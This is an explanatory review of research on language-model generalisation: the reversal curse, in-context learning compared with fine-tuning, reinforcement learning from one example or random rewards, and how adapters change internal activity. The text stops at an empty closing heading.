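However many exposures a model gets to a fact, it may learn to state the fact in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In 30 of these facts the name came first, and in another 30 the description came first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements can be turned around. The researchers then asked about the 60 one-way facts in both directions:

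| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. A model could score zero and still have learned something, so the researchers also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, which covered four sizes of GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Training on more facts didn't help either. In the tests on the smallest GPT-3, the model went through the data ten times and saw each fact 300 times. Yet GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement in its prompt.

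The same failure appeared with instructions. After training on sentences like "Answer this question with this answer", Llama models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. When the instructions put the answer before the question, the models scored below 7%, which the researchers attribute to chance.

Evidence from real facts is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. The test included only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, which favours that direction. It also couldn't account for how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4's training may also have led it to avoid some questions about private individuals, though Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

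"A is B" is only shorthand for facts of this kind. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid statement. For example, "a dog is an animal" doesn't imply that an animal is a dog. A fair test therefore needs a relation that has an inverse, such as "is the director of", whose inverse is "was directed by".

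### Why next-word training favours one direction

When a model trains on a sentence with the name first, the training objective rewards it for two things (leaving out the connecting words):

log P(sentence) = log P(name) + log P(description | name)

Training on text that gives the name before the description never rewards the model for a high P(name | description), which the reversed question requires. In principle the model has the information to answer. By Bayes' theorem, P(name | description) is proportional to P(name) × P(description | name), so one could try each of the 30 names and see which makes the description most probable. But the model has to produce the name directly, and training has not adjusted its weights to do that.

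Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A to include information about B. The update may not add information about A to the representation of B, though that would also make sense, because it depends only on predicting B from A. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can find the description that matches the question and copy the name next to it, so it doesn't need a stored link from B to A.

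If this explanation is right, training that makes the model predict the name from the description should fix the failure. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested two such methods in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Masked language modelling hides parts of a sentence and trains the model to fill them in using the words on both sides. The other method keeps next-word training but precedes each full sentence with a copy that has gaps. Most of the training facts appeared in both directions, and the researchers tested the models on facts that had appeared in only one.

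| Data | Next-word training | Masked language modelling | Next-word training with a gapped copy | Name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is the most informative, because it shows that accuracy fell to zero when the researchers still hid other parts of the sentence but never the name. The two successful methods are harder to compare, because on the nonsense words and celebrities one used a model with 340 million weights and the other a model with 4 billion.

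A model trained on artificial symbols with next-word prediction saw 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in only one. An ideal learner would take the 19,800 as overwhelming evidence that facts in this world can be reversed, and would reverse the other 200. The model learned the individual statements but did not learn to reverse those 200.

Even when training succeeds, the model may not learn a single fact that works in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the model's internal activity for a fact remained far from its activity for the reverse. A linear classifier also couldn't reliably tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. The researchers conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries, although their test can't rule out a more complicated link.

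Other work also points to the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal test for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They explain that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

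### The same documents in the prompt and in training

Berglund and colleagues mentioned only briefly that models can reverse facts given in a prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, systematically compared fine-tuning with prompting, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then asked the same questions. For the largest data sets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because the model did worse with very long prompts.

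Most of the documents used invented words, so the model couldn't know the answers from pretraining. One set had 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Another set had 69 syllogisms. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to choose "All troff are yomp" from six possible statements about troff and yomp.

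The largest set described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The researchers took real facts and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that "gruds are a type of abmes" might mean that dogs are a type of mammal. Questions about this set included rephrased facts, reversals, syllogisms and inferences about categories whose parent category was the only thing given in training. The researchers also used Berglund's celebrities, offering three wrong names alongside the right one.

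| Test | Fine-tuning | Documents in the prompt | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversals | Near zero | Near perfect | About as good as the prompt |
| Nonsense-word reversals | Worst | Somewhat better | Best |
| Separate syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Best overall |
| Reversals within the 110 categories | Above chance | Better | Also better |
| Categories with only the parent known | Poor | Hardly better | Still difficult |

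The near-zero score on celebrities is lower than the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose a name that had followed a description in training, whatever the question. So it had not only failed to reverse the facts but also learned a strong preference for certain names as answers.

Fine-tuning did generalise in some cases. On the separate syllogisms, a model can sometimes succeed by association, because "All X include Z" is a natural continuation of "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", and is also correct. The same shortcut fails if "all" becomes "some", which may be why the prompt worked much better overall.

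Reversals within the 110 categories were another exception. For example, training may include "birds include eagles" while the test asks for "eagles are a type of bird". If another document mentions that eagles have wings, the model has another way to infer the answer. So models can sometimes learn a reversal from training when related facts support it, though putting the text in the prompt still worked better.

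The prompt's advantage also depends on the model and the words. Fine-tuning beat the prompt on some tests, including syllogisms, with a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that has 8 billion weights. Performance from the prompt fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, so the prompt might work better on ordinary text than it did in the tests with nonsense words. The researchers tested only these Gemini models, so we don't know how large the gap would be in others.

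### Training on the model's own inferences

To improve fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues used a model's ability to reason about text in its prompt. They prompted the model to restate each training sentence and draw conclusions from it. They also gave it the whole training set and asked for the consequences of one document at a time. They then added its output to the fine-tuning data. This improved performance on all the main data sets, and on the 110 categories, fine-tuning on the expanded data often beat putting the documents in the prompt.

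The method works because it changes the data, while fine-tuning still generalises in the same way. Once the model has written "glon are less dangerous than femp", it can train on the direction that the test requires. The instructions for restating sentences included a reversal as an example, so success on reversals doesn't show that the method would produce inferences that nobody had thought of. The request for all the consequences of a document was less specific and generally gave the best results on the 110 categories.

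The original documents implied everything in the added text. The model could draw these conclusions when it read the documents in a prompt, but ordinary fine-tuning on the documents didn't lead it to draw them. Generating the inferences takes extra computation before training, but the model can then answer later questions without the documents in its prompt.

The added inferences also helped more when each sentence was a separate training example. A restatement that directly follows the original is easy to predict, so it changes the weights less than it would on its own.

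### Following a rule or comparing with examples

Reversal tests ask whether a model can use a fact in a new way. A different test asks how it classifies a new input when one simple rule explains all the examples. In the review example, suppose a model sees three kinds of review:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| Long and favourable | 1 |
| Short and favourable | 1 |
| Short and hostile | 0 |
| Long and hostile | ? |

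Tone alone explains the three known labels, so a learner that generalises by this rule will label the long hostile review 0. A learner that generalises by similarity will instead compare that review with each example. It matches the long favourable review, labelled 1, in length and the short hostile review, labelled 0, in tone. It is equally similar to both, so this learner will choose each label half the time.

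In 2022, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues used this design in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. They first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial inputs, each made of two lists of numbers, one for each feature. Transformers that had learned the three labelled combinations in their weights classified the fourth entirely by the rule. When the combinations appeared only in the context, the transformers split their answers evenly, as a learner using similarity would. They had already learned to use examples in context, but from tasks that could be solved by either the rule or similarity, so this training didn't favour similarity.

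Training can change a transformer's preference for similarity in context. When the researchers trained one on sequences that could only be solved by a rule, it used rules in context too. They also tested language models with up to 70 billion weights, using words for shapes and colours as the features and nonsense words as the labels. The largest model partly followed the rule, the 7-billion-weight model did so less, and the 1-billion-weight model relied almost entirely on similarity. The researchers suggest that language has a rule-like structure which larger models learn to use. They didn't test what language models do with examples stored in their weights, because this would have required retraining them.

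These results need not conflict with the reversal experiments, in which learning in the weights looks less flexible. In Chan's test, the model always receives an input and predicts a label. A model can learn a simple rule from inputs to labels and still be unable to go from a label to an input. The small transformers were also very different from pretrained language models, so their complete split between rules and similarity may not apply to fine-tuning a large one.

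### Formal languages

Two papers from 2026 compare in-context learning and fine-tuning on tasks where the researchers control every example. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used formal languages, which are sets of strings generated by exact rules. For example, one rule replaces a symbol with "6 5" half the time and "6 4 5" the other half. They gave 18 open models (0.5 to 13 billion weights) up to 1,024 strings from such a language, without instructions.

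The models' probabilities for correct strings can't be compared directly, because fine-tuning changes the weights while in-context learning changes the prompt. The test was therefore whether each model gave correct strings higher probabilities than strings with one small error. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Scores for in-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. On new strings from the same language, most models did better with fine-tuning, although in-context learning came close in a few. In-context learning did worst when the strings used tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining, which suggests it depends more on familiar material than fine-tuning does.

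To test the models on unfamiliar cases, the researchers changed between one and five rules of the language. Fine-tuning and in-context learning did about equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was very close to the original. This is weak evidence that the two methods are equally flexible, because the examples contained no information about the changed rules, so even a perfect learner of the original language could fail.

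Ghosh and colleagues also measured whether fine-tuning and in-context learning made the same strings easy or hard to predict. The correlation was positive but always below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. So the two methods started with fairly similar biases and diverged as they learned the language better. The measure covers only correct strings, and the result might differ if it included the incorrect strings that each method accepts.

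### Similar accuracy with different biases

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) made the differences easier to see. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, or a point on a square grid. A straight line divided the grid into two classes, labelled "Baz" and "Rud". The researchers gave Llama 3 8B the same examples either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, then tested it on all 10,000 points.

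The two methods reached similar accuracy at similar speeds, but in-context learning showed a stronger bias towards the diagonal. A diagonal boundary separates points by which of the two numbers is larger, a comparison that probably appears often in pretraining. When the true line was at 30° or 60°, the model's answers implied a line closer to 45°. The model also extended labels along rows and columns that contained numbers it had already seen. With fine-tuning, some of the same angles were also easier than others.

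The order of the examples could produce a different bias. When "Baz" and "Rud" alternated strictly, both the alternation and the line on the grid explained every label. The model continued the alternation, so it gave every new point the same label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. Ordinary fine-tuning presents each example separately, so alternation isn't available as a rule in the same way.

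The researchers also compared the model's internal activity for different points. With in-context learning, the activity reflected details of each input throughout the layers, whereas with fine-tuning it had mostly collapsed into two groups, one for each label, by the middle layers. LoRA reduced this collapse but didn't remove the difference from in-context learning. Losing details that don't affect the label could make it harder to use what was learned for another purpose. However, the experiment shows only that the collapse and the weaker biases occur together, because the researchers didn't change the internal activity to test whether generalisation changed with it.

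### When the two methods generalise similarly

Earlier studies often compared in-context learning in GPT-3 with fine-tuning in models hundreds of times smaller. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) instead compared both methods on the same OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, and the same number of examples, usually 16. The models judged whether one sentence implied another or whether two questions meant the same thing. For sentence implication, the harder test included pairs in which the first sentence shared many words with the second but didn't imply it, so a model that relied on shared words would get them wrong.

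The accuracy of both methods varied greatly between sets of examples and was generally higher in larger models. On the harder test, fine-tuning often did better than in-context learning. After training on the standard RTE set, its average accuracy was 12 points higher at 6.7 billion weights and 11 points higher at 13 billion, but 2 points lower at 30 billion. These figures use the version of each fine-tuned model that did best on familiar examples. Choosing the version that did best on the harder test made fine-tuning look better, but that choice uses information about the test that in-context learning doesn't get.

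Both methods did poorly on the question pairs. Only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models scored higher than they would have by always giving the more common answer. So "similar generalisation" sometimes meant that models had not learned much from either method.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The most important difference between these studies is what they tested. Mosbach's models had to apply the same judgement to new sentences, and the formal-language models had to recognise more strings, which is what fine-tuning trains a model to do. Lampinen's hardest questions required the model to use a fact in a direction or combination it had never practised. Lampinen and colleagues' results support this explanation. With the same model and documents, the prompt's advantage on the 110 categories was much larger for reversals and syllogisms than for rephrased facts.

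Model quality also matters. In-context learning was weak in most of the OPT models and varied widely across the 18 models in the formal-language tests. Gemini 1.5 Flash could use a whole training set in its prompt, but its smaller version lost some of this advantage. A comparison that matches the number of weights exactly can therefore still depend on how well pretraining prepared the model to learn from a prompt.

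Other differences could shift the result in either direction. Ghosh and colleagues note that some papers favouring in-context learning had fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, which may be too little. They also repeated their comparison on MNLI, another sentence-implication dataset that Mosbach had used. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on unfamiliar examples from MNLI, which it had not done on formal languages. They suspect that the models had seen some of this public data in pretraining and that the dataset doesn't separate familiar from unfamiliar cases clearly enough.

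The number of examples can change which method works better on the same task. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini an invented procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions. In-context learning generally did better with few examples but changed little as they added more, while fine-tuning kept improving.

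## Whether brief training adds a skill or switches on an existing one

A single training example can sometimes improve a model as much as a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on one geometry problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave the same score. Across six mathematics tests, the model averaged 17.6% before training, 35.7% after training on one problem and 35.9% after training on all of them.

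One geometry problem can't contain the algebra, number theory and probability that MATH500 tests. Training may only have brought out abilities the model already had, which researchers call elicitation. Or the model may have developed them by practising on that problem. The scores may also partly measure something other than mathematical ability.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of problem. Wang and colleagues trained a model on each of 14 problems separately, and 12 of them raised its MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The other two gave the model almost no rewards, because one had a wrong stored answer and the other was too hard, but they still raised the score by 18 and 9 points. Training on one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0% to 79.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's only from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on the 1,209 problems didn't help the Llama model much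 either. The researchers saved many versions of each model during training and reported the one that did best on the tests, so all the scores after training are probably a little too high.

### How one problem keeps giving a signal

Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, which gave 1,024 attempts per training step. A program gave an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the stored one and 0 if it didn't. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then compared each attempt with the others in its group of eight:

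advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of the eight attempts are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If seven are right, each right one gets 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right, the rewards don't differ, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

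Before step 100, the model was already solving its training problem nearly every time, but its test scores kept rising. When it trained on the geometry problem, its average score on the six tests rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an entropy term in the training objective, which rewards varied output and so causes occasional mistakes. At an accuracy of 99.5%, about five of the 1,024 attempts in each step still fail, and each failure gets a large negative advantage. Without the entropy term, test scores improved little after about step 150. The researchers suggest that the reward keeps the model's reasoning correct while the entropy term encourages it to try new approaches, but they haven't tested this rigorously.

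After 1,400 steps or more, the model's reasoning on the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems stayed readable. The model had only one training example, but by then it had attempted it more than 1.4 million times.

### How much of the gain is answer format

The grading program looks for a final answer in a box. Before training, only about 60% of the small model's responses to MATH500 had a boxed answer. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues trained the model with a reward for any readable final answer, right or wrong. For this comparison they used another of their best training problems, about the pressure of wind on a sail.

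| What the model received | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| The sail problem with a solution, in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| 20 steps of training for varied output, with no reward | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Training on the sail problem, reward for format only | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Training on the sail problem, reward for the right answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Training on 1,209 problems, reward for right answers | 73.6% | 35.9% |

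The format reward alone produced 80% of the sail problem's gain on MATH500 and two-thirds of its average gain. Rewarding the correct answer added another 7.4 points on MATH500 and 5.8 on average.

Learning the format involves more than learning to put a finished answer in a box. When another language model graded the responses and ignored the boxes, it judged 35.8% of the untrained model's answers correct, almost the same share as the marking program did, so few correct answers had been marked wrong for lacking a box. About 40% of the untrained model's MATH500 responses ended in repetition, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish a response instead of repeating itself.

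Putting an example in the prompt gives stronger evidence that brief training switches on an existing skill, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 51.0% on MATH500 without an example, 75.4% with the sail problem and a solution the model had written in its prompt, and 79.2% after training. Prompting alone therefore produced most of the gain seen after training.

Rewarding the right answer did matter, although the stored answer didn't have to be exact. For the sail problem it was 12.8, though 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model usually set up the problem correctly but gave varying results for the last step, a cube root. It answered 12.7 in 57.8% of samples and 12.8 in 6.3%. Changing the stored answer to 12.7 made little difference. When the stored answer was 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, the best MATH500 score was only 57.0%.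 When it was a wrong number that the model never guessed, the best score was 64.4%, about the same as with the format reward.

Format can also make a skill seem to transfer to other subjects. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using three multiple-choice tests on other material. A marking program that accepts only boxed answers counts "The correct answer is B" as wrong, even when B is correct. Lyu therefore re-marked the same outputs with a program that accepts either form. On four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. Pooled over all the comparisons, format accounted for 82% of the gain. An independent check, using language models to read the responses, gave 77%.

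The share of the gain that comes from format depends on how the model writes its answers before training. On free-form mathematics tests, Lyu's models almost always boxed their answers both before and after training, so format added almost nothing. Format also accounted for almost none of the gain in one pair of 32-billion-weight models.

### Random rewards and memorised tests

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to the answer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, random rewards raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model and found the same contrast, with the Qwen model improving even when wrong answers were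 rewarded.

If a coin toss decides each reward, right and wrong attempts have the same advantage on average, and the updates should roughly cancel out. One explanation of why they don't is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a word with probability 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, because that is an increase of only 11%. Random updates may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. This would help Qwen2.5-Math, which often reasons in the style of computer code, if that style leads to better answers.

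*Checking the Checkers* also describes an opposing view that this effect is too small to explain the gains and that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. Under all three explanations, the useful behaviour existed before training.

A more serious objection to the scores is that the model may have memorised the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of the text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that remembers a problem may also remember its solution, and training could make it recall more solutions. On a test free of memorised problems, only training with correct rewards gave stable gains.

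Wang's results on newer problems don't settle how much memorisation contributed. On the 2025 AIME competition, which took place after Qwen2.5-Math was released, training on the sail problem raised the small model's score from 4.6% to 7.1%, less than one extra problem out of 30. But training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 8.3%, so the test was probably too hard to show much improvement from either.

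Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem by generating new arithmetic questions. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Each version wrote a set of answers, and the researchers gave these answers random rewards. They then trained both versions on both sets, 16 times each:

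| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

With identical answers and rewards, the later version gained more both times. The number of good answers that happened to get a reward was the same for both versions, so the difference must come from the state of the model.

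The best runs are less impressive than they look, because random updates help some runs and harm others, and choosing the best of 16 requires knowing the right answers. The best score was 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so most runs improved little or got worse. This variation may also explain why other researchers saw hardly any benefit from random rewards in OLMo-2.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real questions. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23%. Random tokens can't teach arithmetic, so the instruction must have brought out behaviour that the random rewards could strengthen.

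### One problem for several sciences

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one problem can also improve a model in other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, for 140 steps. The average in the table covers eight subject groups, including engineering and computer science.

| Method | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average of eight groups |
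|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 20.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| One prealgebra problem in the prompt | 22.3% | 11.2% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 19.4% |
| Training on the MATH set (about 8,000 problems) | 37.2% | 12.8% | 10.0% | 31.4% | 19.5% |
| Training on 1,389 selected problems | 38.0% | 11.6% | 11.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| Training on one geometry problem | 15.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 55.1% | 23.8% |
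| Training on one prealgebra problem | 38.0% | 17.4% | 12.2% | 51.7% | 29.2% |
| Training on one artificial problem | 38.3% | 20.6% | 15.7% | 54.2% | 30.8% |

Language models wrote the artificial problem, which combines biology, chemistry and physics. The task is to find how many photons of violet light would break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The stored answer is 2, but by the problem's figures, two photons supply about 598.5 kilojoules per mole and breaking the bonds takes 600, so the strict answer is 3. As with the sail problem, a slightly wrong answer did no obvious harm.

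Li and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen problem can strengthen reasoning across subjects, and that the best problems draw on many mathematical skills. But much of the improvement outside mathematics seems to come from answering in the right format. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, and the untrained model scored 5.1% in biology, which is probably lower than it would have got by choosing options at random, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. Putting a mathematics problem in the prompt raised the untrained model's biology score to 40.3%. Training on the geometry problem gave the highest biology score in the table but made the model worse at mathematics, which is hard to explain as a general improvement in reasoning.

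Comparing training on one problem with training on thousands is more informative, because all of those models had been trained. The models trained on one problem did better on average than those trained on the larger sets, mainly outside mathematics. Li and colleagues think that long training on mathematics makes the model too specialised. The averages for the best single problems are within two points of one another, so they are weak evidence about what makes a problem good for training.

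### Training on easy and hard problems

A reward can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes, so it may learn nothing from a hard problem. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simple task. The model sees two chains in scrambled order, such as A→B→C→D and P→Q→R→S, and a starting point such as B. It writes letters one at a time until it reaches the end of a chain, and is rewarded only if that end is the right one, here D.

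Under standard assumptions about computation, a transformer with a fixed number of layers must write out intermediate steps to solve long chains reliably. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain step by step if enough of its training examples start near the end. The method then works from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than those it trained on. Without such examples, the model's behaviour hardly changes, even if training time grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

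To see why in a simplified case, suppose an untrained model jumps to the other chain in a quarter of its steps. After one step it is on the right chain 75% of the time, so a reward is good evidence that the step was correct. After 20 steps it is on the right chain 50.00005% of the time, so a reward gives almost no information about which steps were correct.

The proof covers a very simple transformer, but the researchers also report supporting experiments with Qwen models on mathematics. Wang's results fit the theory too. Before training, the model could nearly solve the sail problem, and training on the problem that was too hard for it produced the smallest gain of the 14.

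The theory also shows that a model can improve greatly without already having the skill. The transformer starts with only a slight tendency to move in the right direction and ends with a reliable method, although the reward never shows it a correct step. Mao and colleagues point out that a mathematics question already determines its answer, so a model can get better at working out answers without receiving new facts.

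Some researchers therefore test whether the untrained model could already solve a problem if given enough attempts. If it succeeds with probability p each time, its chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90%, the model does far better with one attempt but only slightly better with 256. Some studies that compare models over many attempts find that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, and may even reduce the number of problems a model can solve. Others find that it produces new strategies on unfamiliar tasks.

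Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute the disagreement to how well the model already knows the material. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the common digits reduced pass@k. Training on the rare digits raised it at first, but it later fell as the network forgot the common ones. In language models, training on a mix of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems expanded what a model could solve the most, but long training on them made it forget easier ones. This forgetting of familiar material can hide a real gain in ability.

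### Splitting an adaptation into two parts

Test scores can't show what training changed inside the model. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, approached this by comparing a model's internal activity before and after adaptation. For an input x, let h_base(x) be the list of numbers that a given layer produces before adaptation, and h_adapted(x) the list it produces afterwards. The researchers divide the difference into two parts:

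F(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_base(x) = F_shared + F_varying(x)

F_shared is the average of F(x) over all inputs, so it is the same for every input. F_varying(x) is what remains. The squared lengths of the two parts add up on average:

average of ‖F(x)‖² = ‖F_shared‖² + average of ‖F_varying(x)‖²

Suppose adaptation changes a layer's activity by (3, 1) for one input and by (3, −1) for another. The shared part is (3, 0), and the varying parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The changes have an average squared length of 10, and the shared part accounts for 9 of that, or 90%.

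Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA updates for 18 language models on 17 tasks, mostly questions about knowledge and reasoning. The part of the change in a model's activity that was shared across inputs accounted for 83% of the squared length. The change for a typical input pointed in almost the same direction as the average change, with a cosine of 0.91 (1 means the same direction). This alone isn't strong evidence about learning, since a LoRA update with random weights had a cosine of 0.84, presumably because a model's activity is fairly similar for different inputs to the same task.

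The researchers therefore also tested what each part of the update does. A LoRA update ΔW adds ΔW·z(x) to the output of a weight matrix, where z(x) is the matrix's input. If μ is the average of z(x), then

ΔW·z(x) = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z(x) − μ)

Gröger and colleagues ran one test that kept only the constant term ΔW·μ and another that removed it. They applied both tests to the 17 tasks and to nine behaviours. Four were traits, such as answering in a given language or persona, and three were transformations, such as returning the last word of the input. The other two were arbitrary maps, a letter cipher and a lookup table, which the model could learn only from its training examples.

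| What the model learned | Gain kept with the shared part only | Gain kept without the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| 2 arbitrary maps | 74% | 26% |

Adding the same numbers for every input can make a model return each input's last word, because the later layers combine this constant change with what they have computed from the input. The constant only has to select the operation, since the base model can already find the last word. This is similar to task recognition in a prompt.

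The researchers then trained such constants directly, using a shift adapter that adds one fixed list of numbers to each layer's output and changes nothing else. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter has about 40,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 9.2 million in the LoRA update. Averaged over the 18 models and 17 tasks, accuracy rose from 62.0% before adaptation to 74.6% with the shift adapter and 74.5% with LoRA. Although they trained the two separately, the shift pointed in a direction similar to the shared part of the LoRA update (cosine 0.64, compared with 0.06 for a random update).

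Fine-tuning all the weights reached only 71.8%. This probably reflects unsuitable training settings, not a limit on what full fine-tuning can learn, because it can make any change a shift can.

Prompting seems to work differently from fine-tuning. Gröger and colleagues found that the shared part of the change from prompt examples kept less of the gain than the shared part of LoRA's change, and that the two pointed in almost unrelated directions. Prompting and fine-tuning can therefore bring out similar behaviour through different changes inside the model.

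### When abilities become available during pretraining

If a shift only brings out an existing ability, it should fail on a model that doesn't yet have it. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 15 saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, whose main stage of pretraining covered about 3.9 trillion tokens. After only 9 billion tokens, the shift raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On questions about science and specialist subjects, adapted models began to do better than always giving the most common answer only after about 105 billion tokens.

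A shift and LoRA differed most clearly in a test with 42 writing systems, such as Thai script. After 9 billion tokens, a LoRA update could make the model write in 40 to 42 of them, while a shift managed only 7 or 8. The shared part of the LoRA update produced none on its own. After 105 billion tokens, a shift produced 38 to 41, almost as many as LoRA. So LoRA probably had to teach the early model something that it only had to switch on in the later one. The same training method can add an ability at one stage and elicit it at another, and we can't tell which happened from the final behaviour alone.

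Mao and colleagues found a similar sequence with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Versions of OLMo-2 from early in pretraining barely improved even with correct rewards. For later versions, correct rewards worked but random ones had little effect. After the switch to more carefully selected text, some runs with random rewards also improved greatly. Accuracy before reinforcement learning did not predict these differences well. Two versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

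The two studies measured different things, so they don't identify a single point in pretraining when an ability appears. A shift can bring out text classification very early in pretraining, whereas arithmetic seems to need far more pretraining before a reward can improve it. The improvement after the switch in training text shows that the kind of text matters as well as the amount.

### Random weight changes that improve a task

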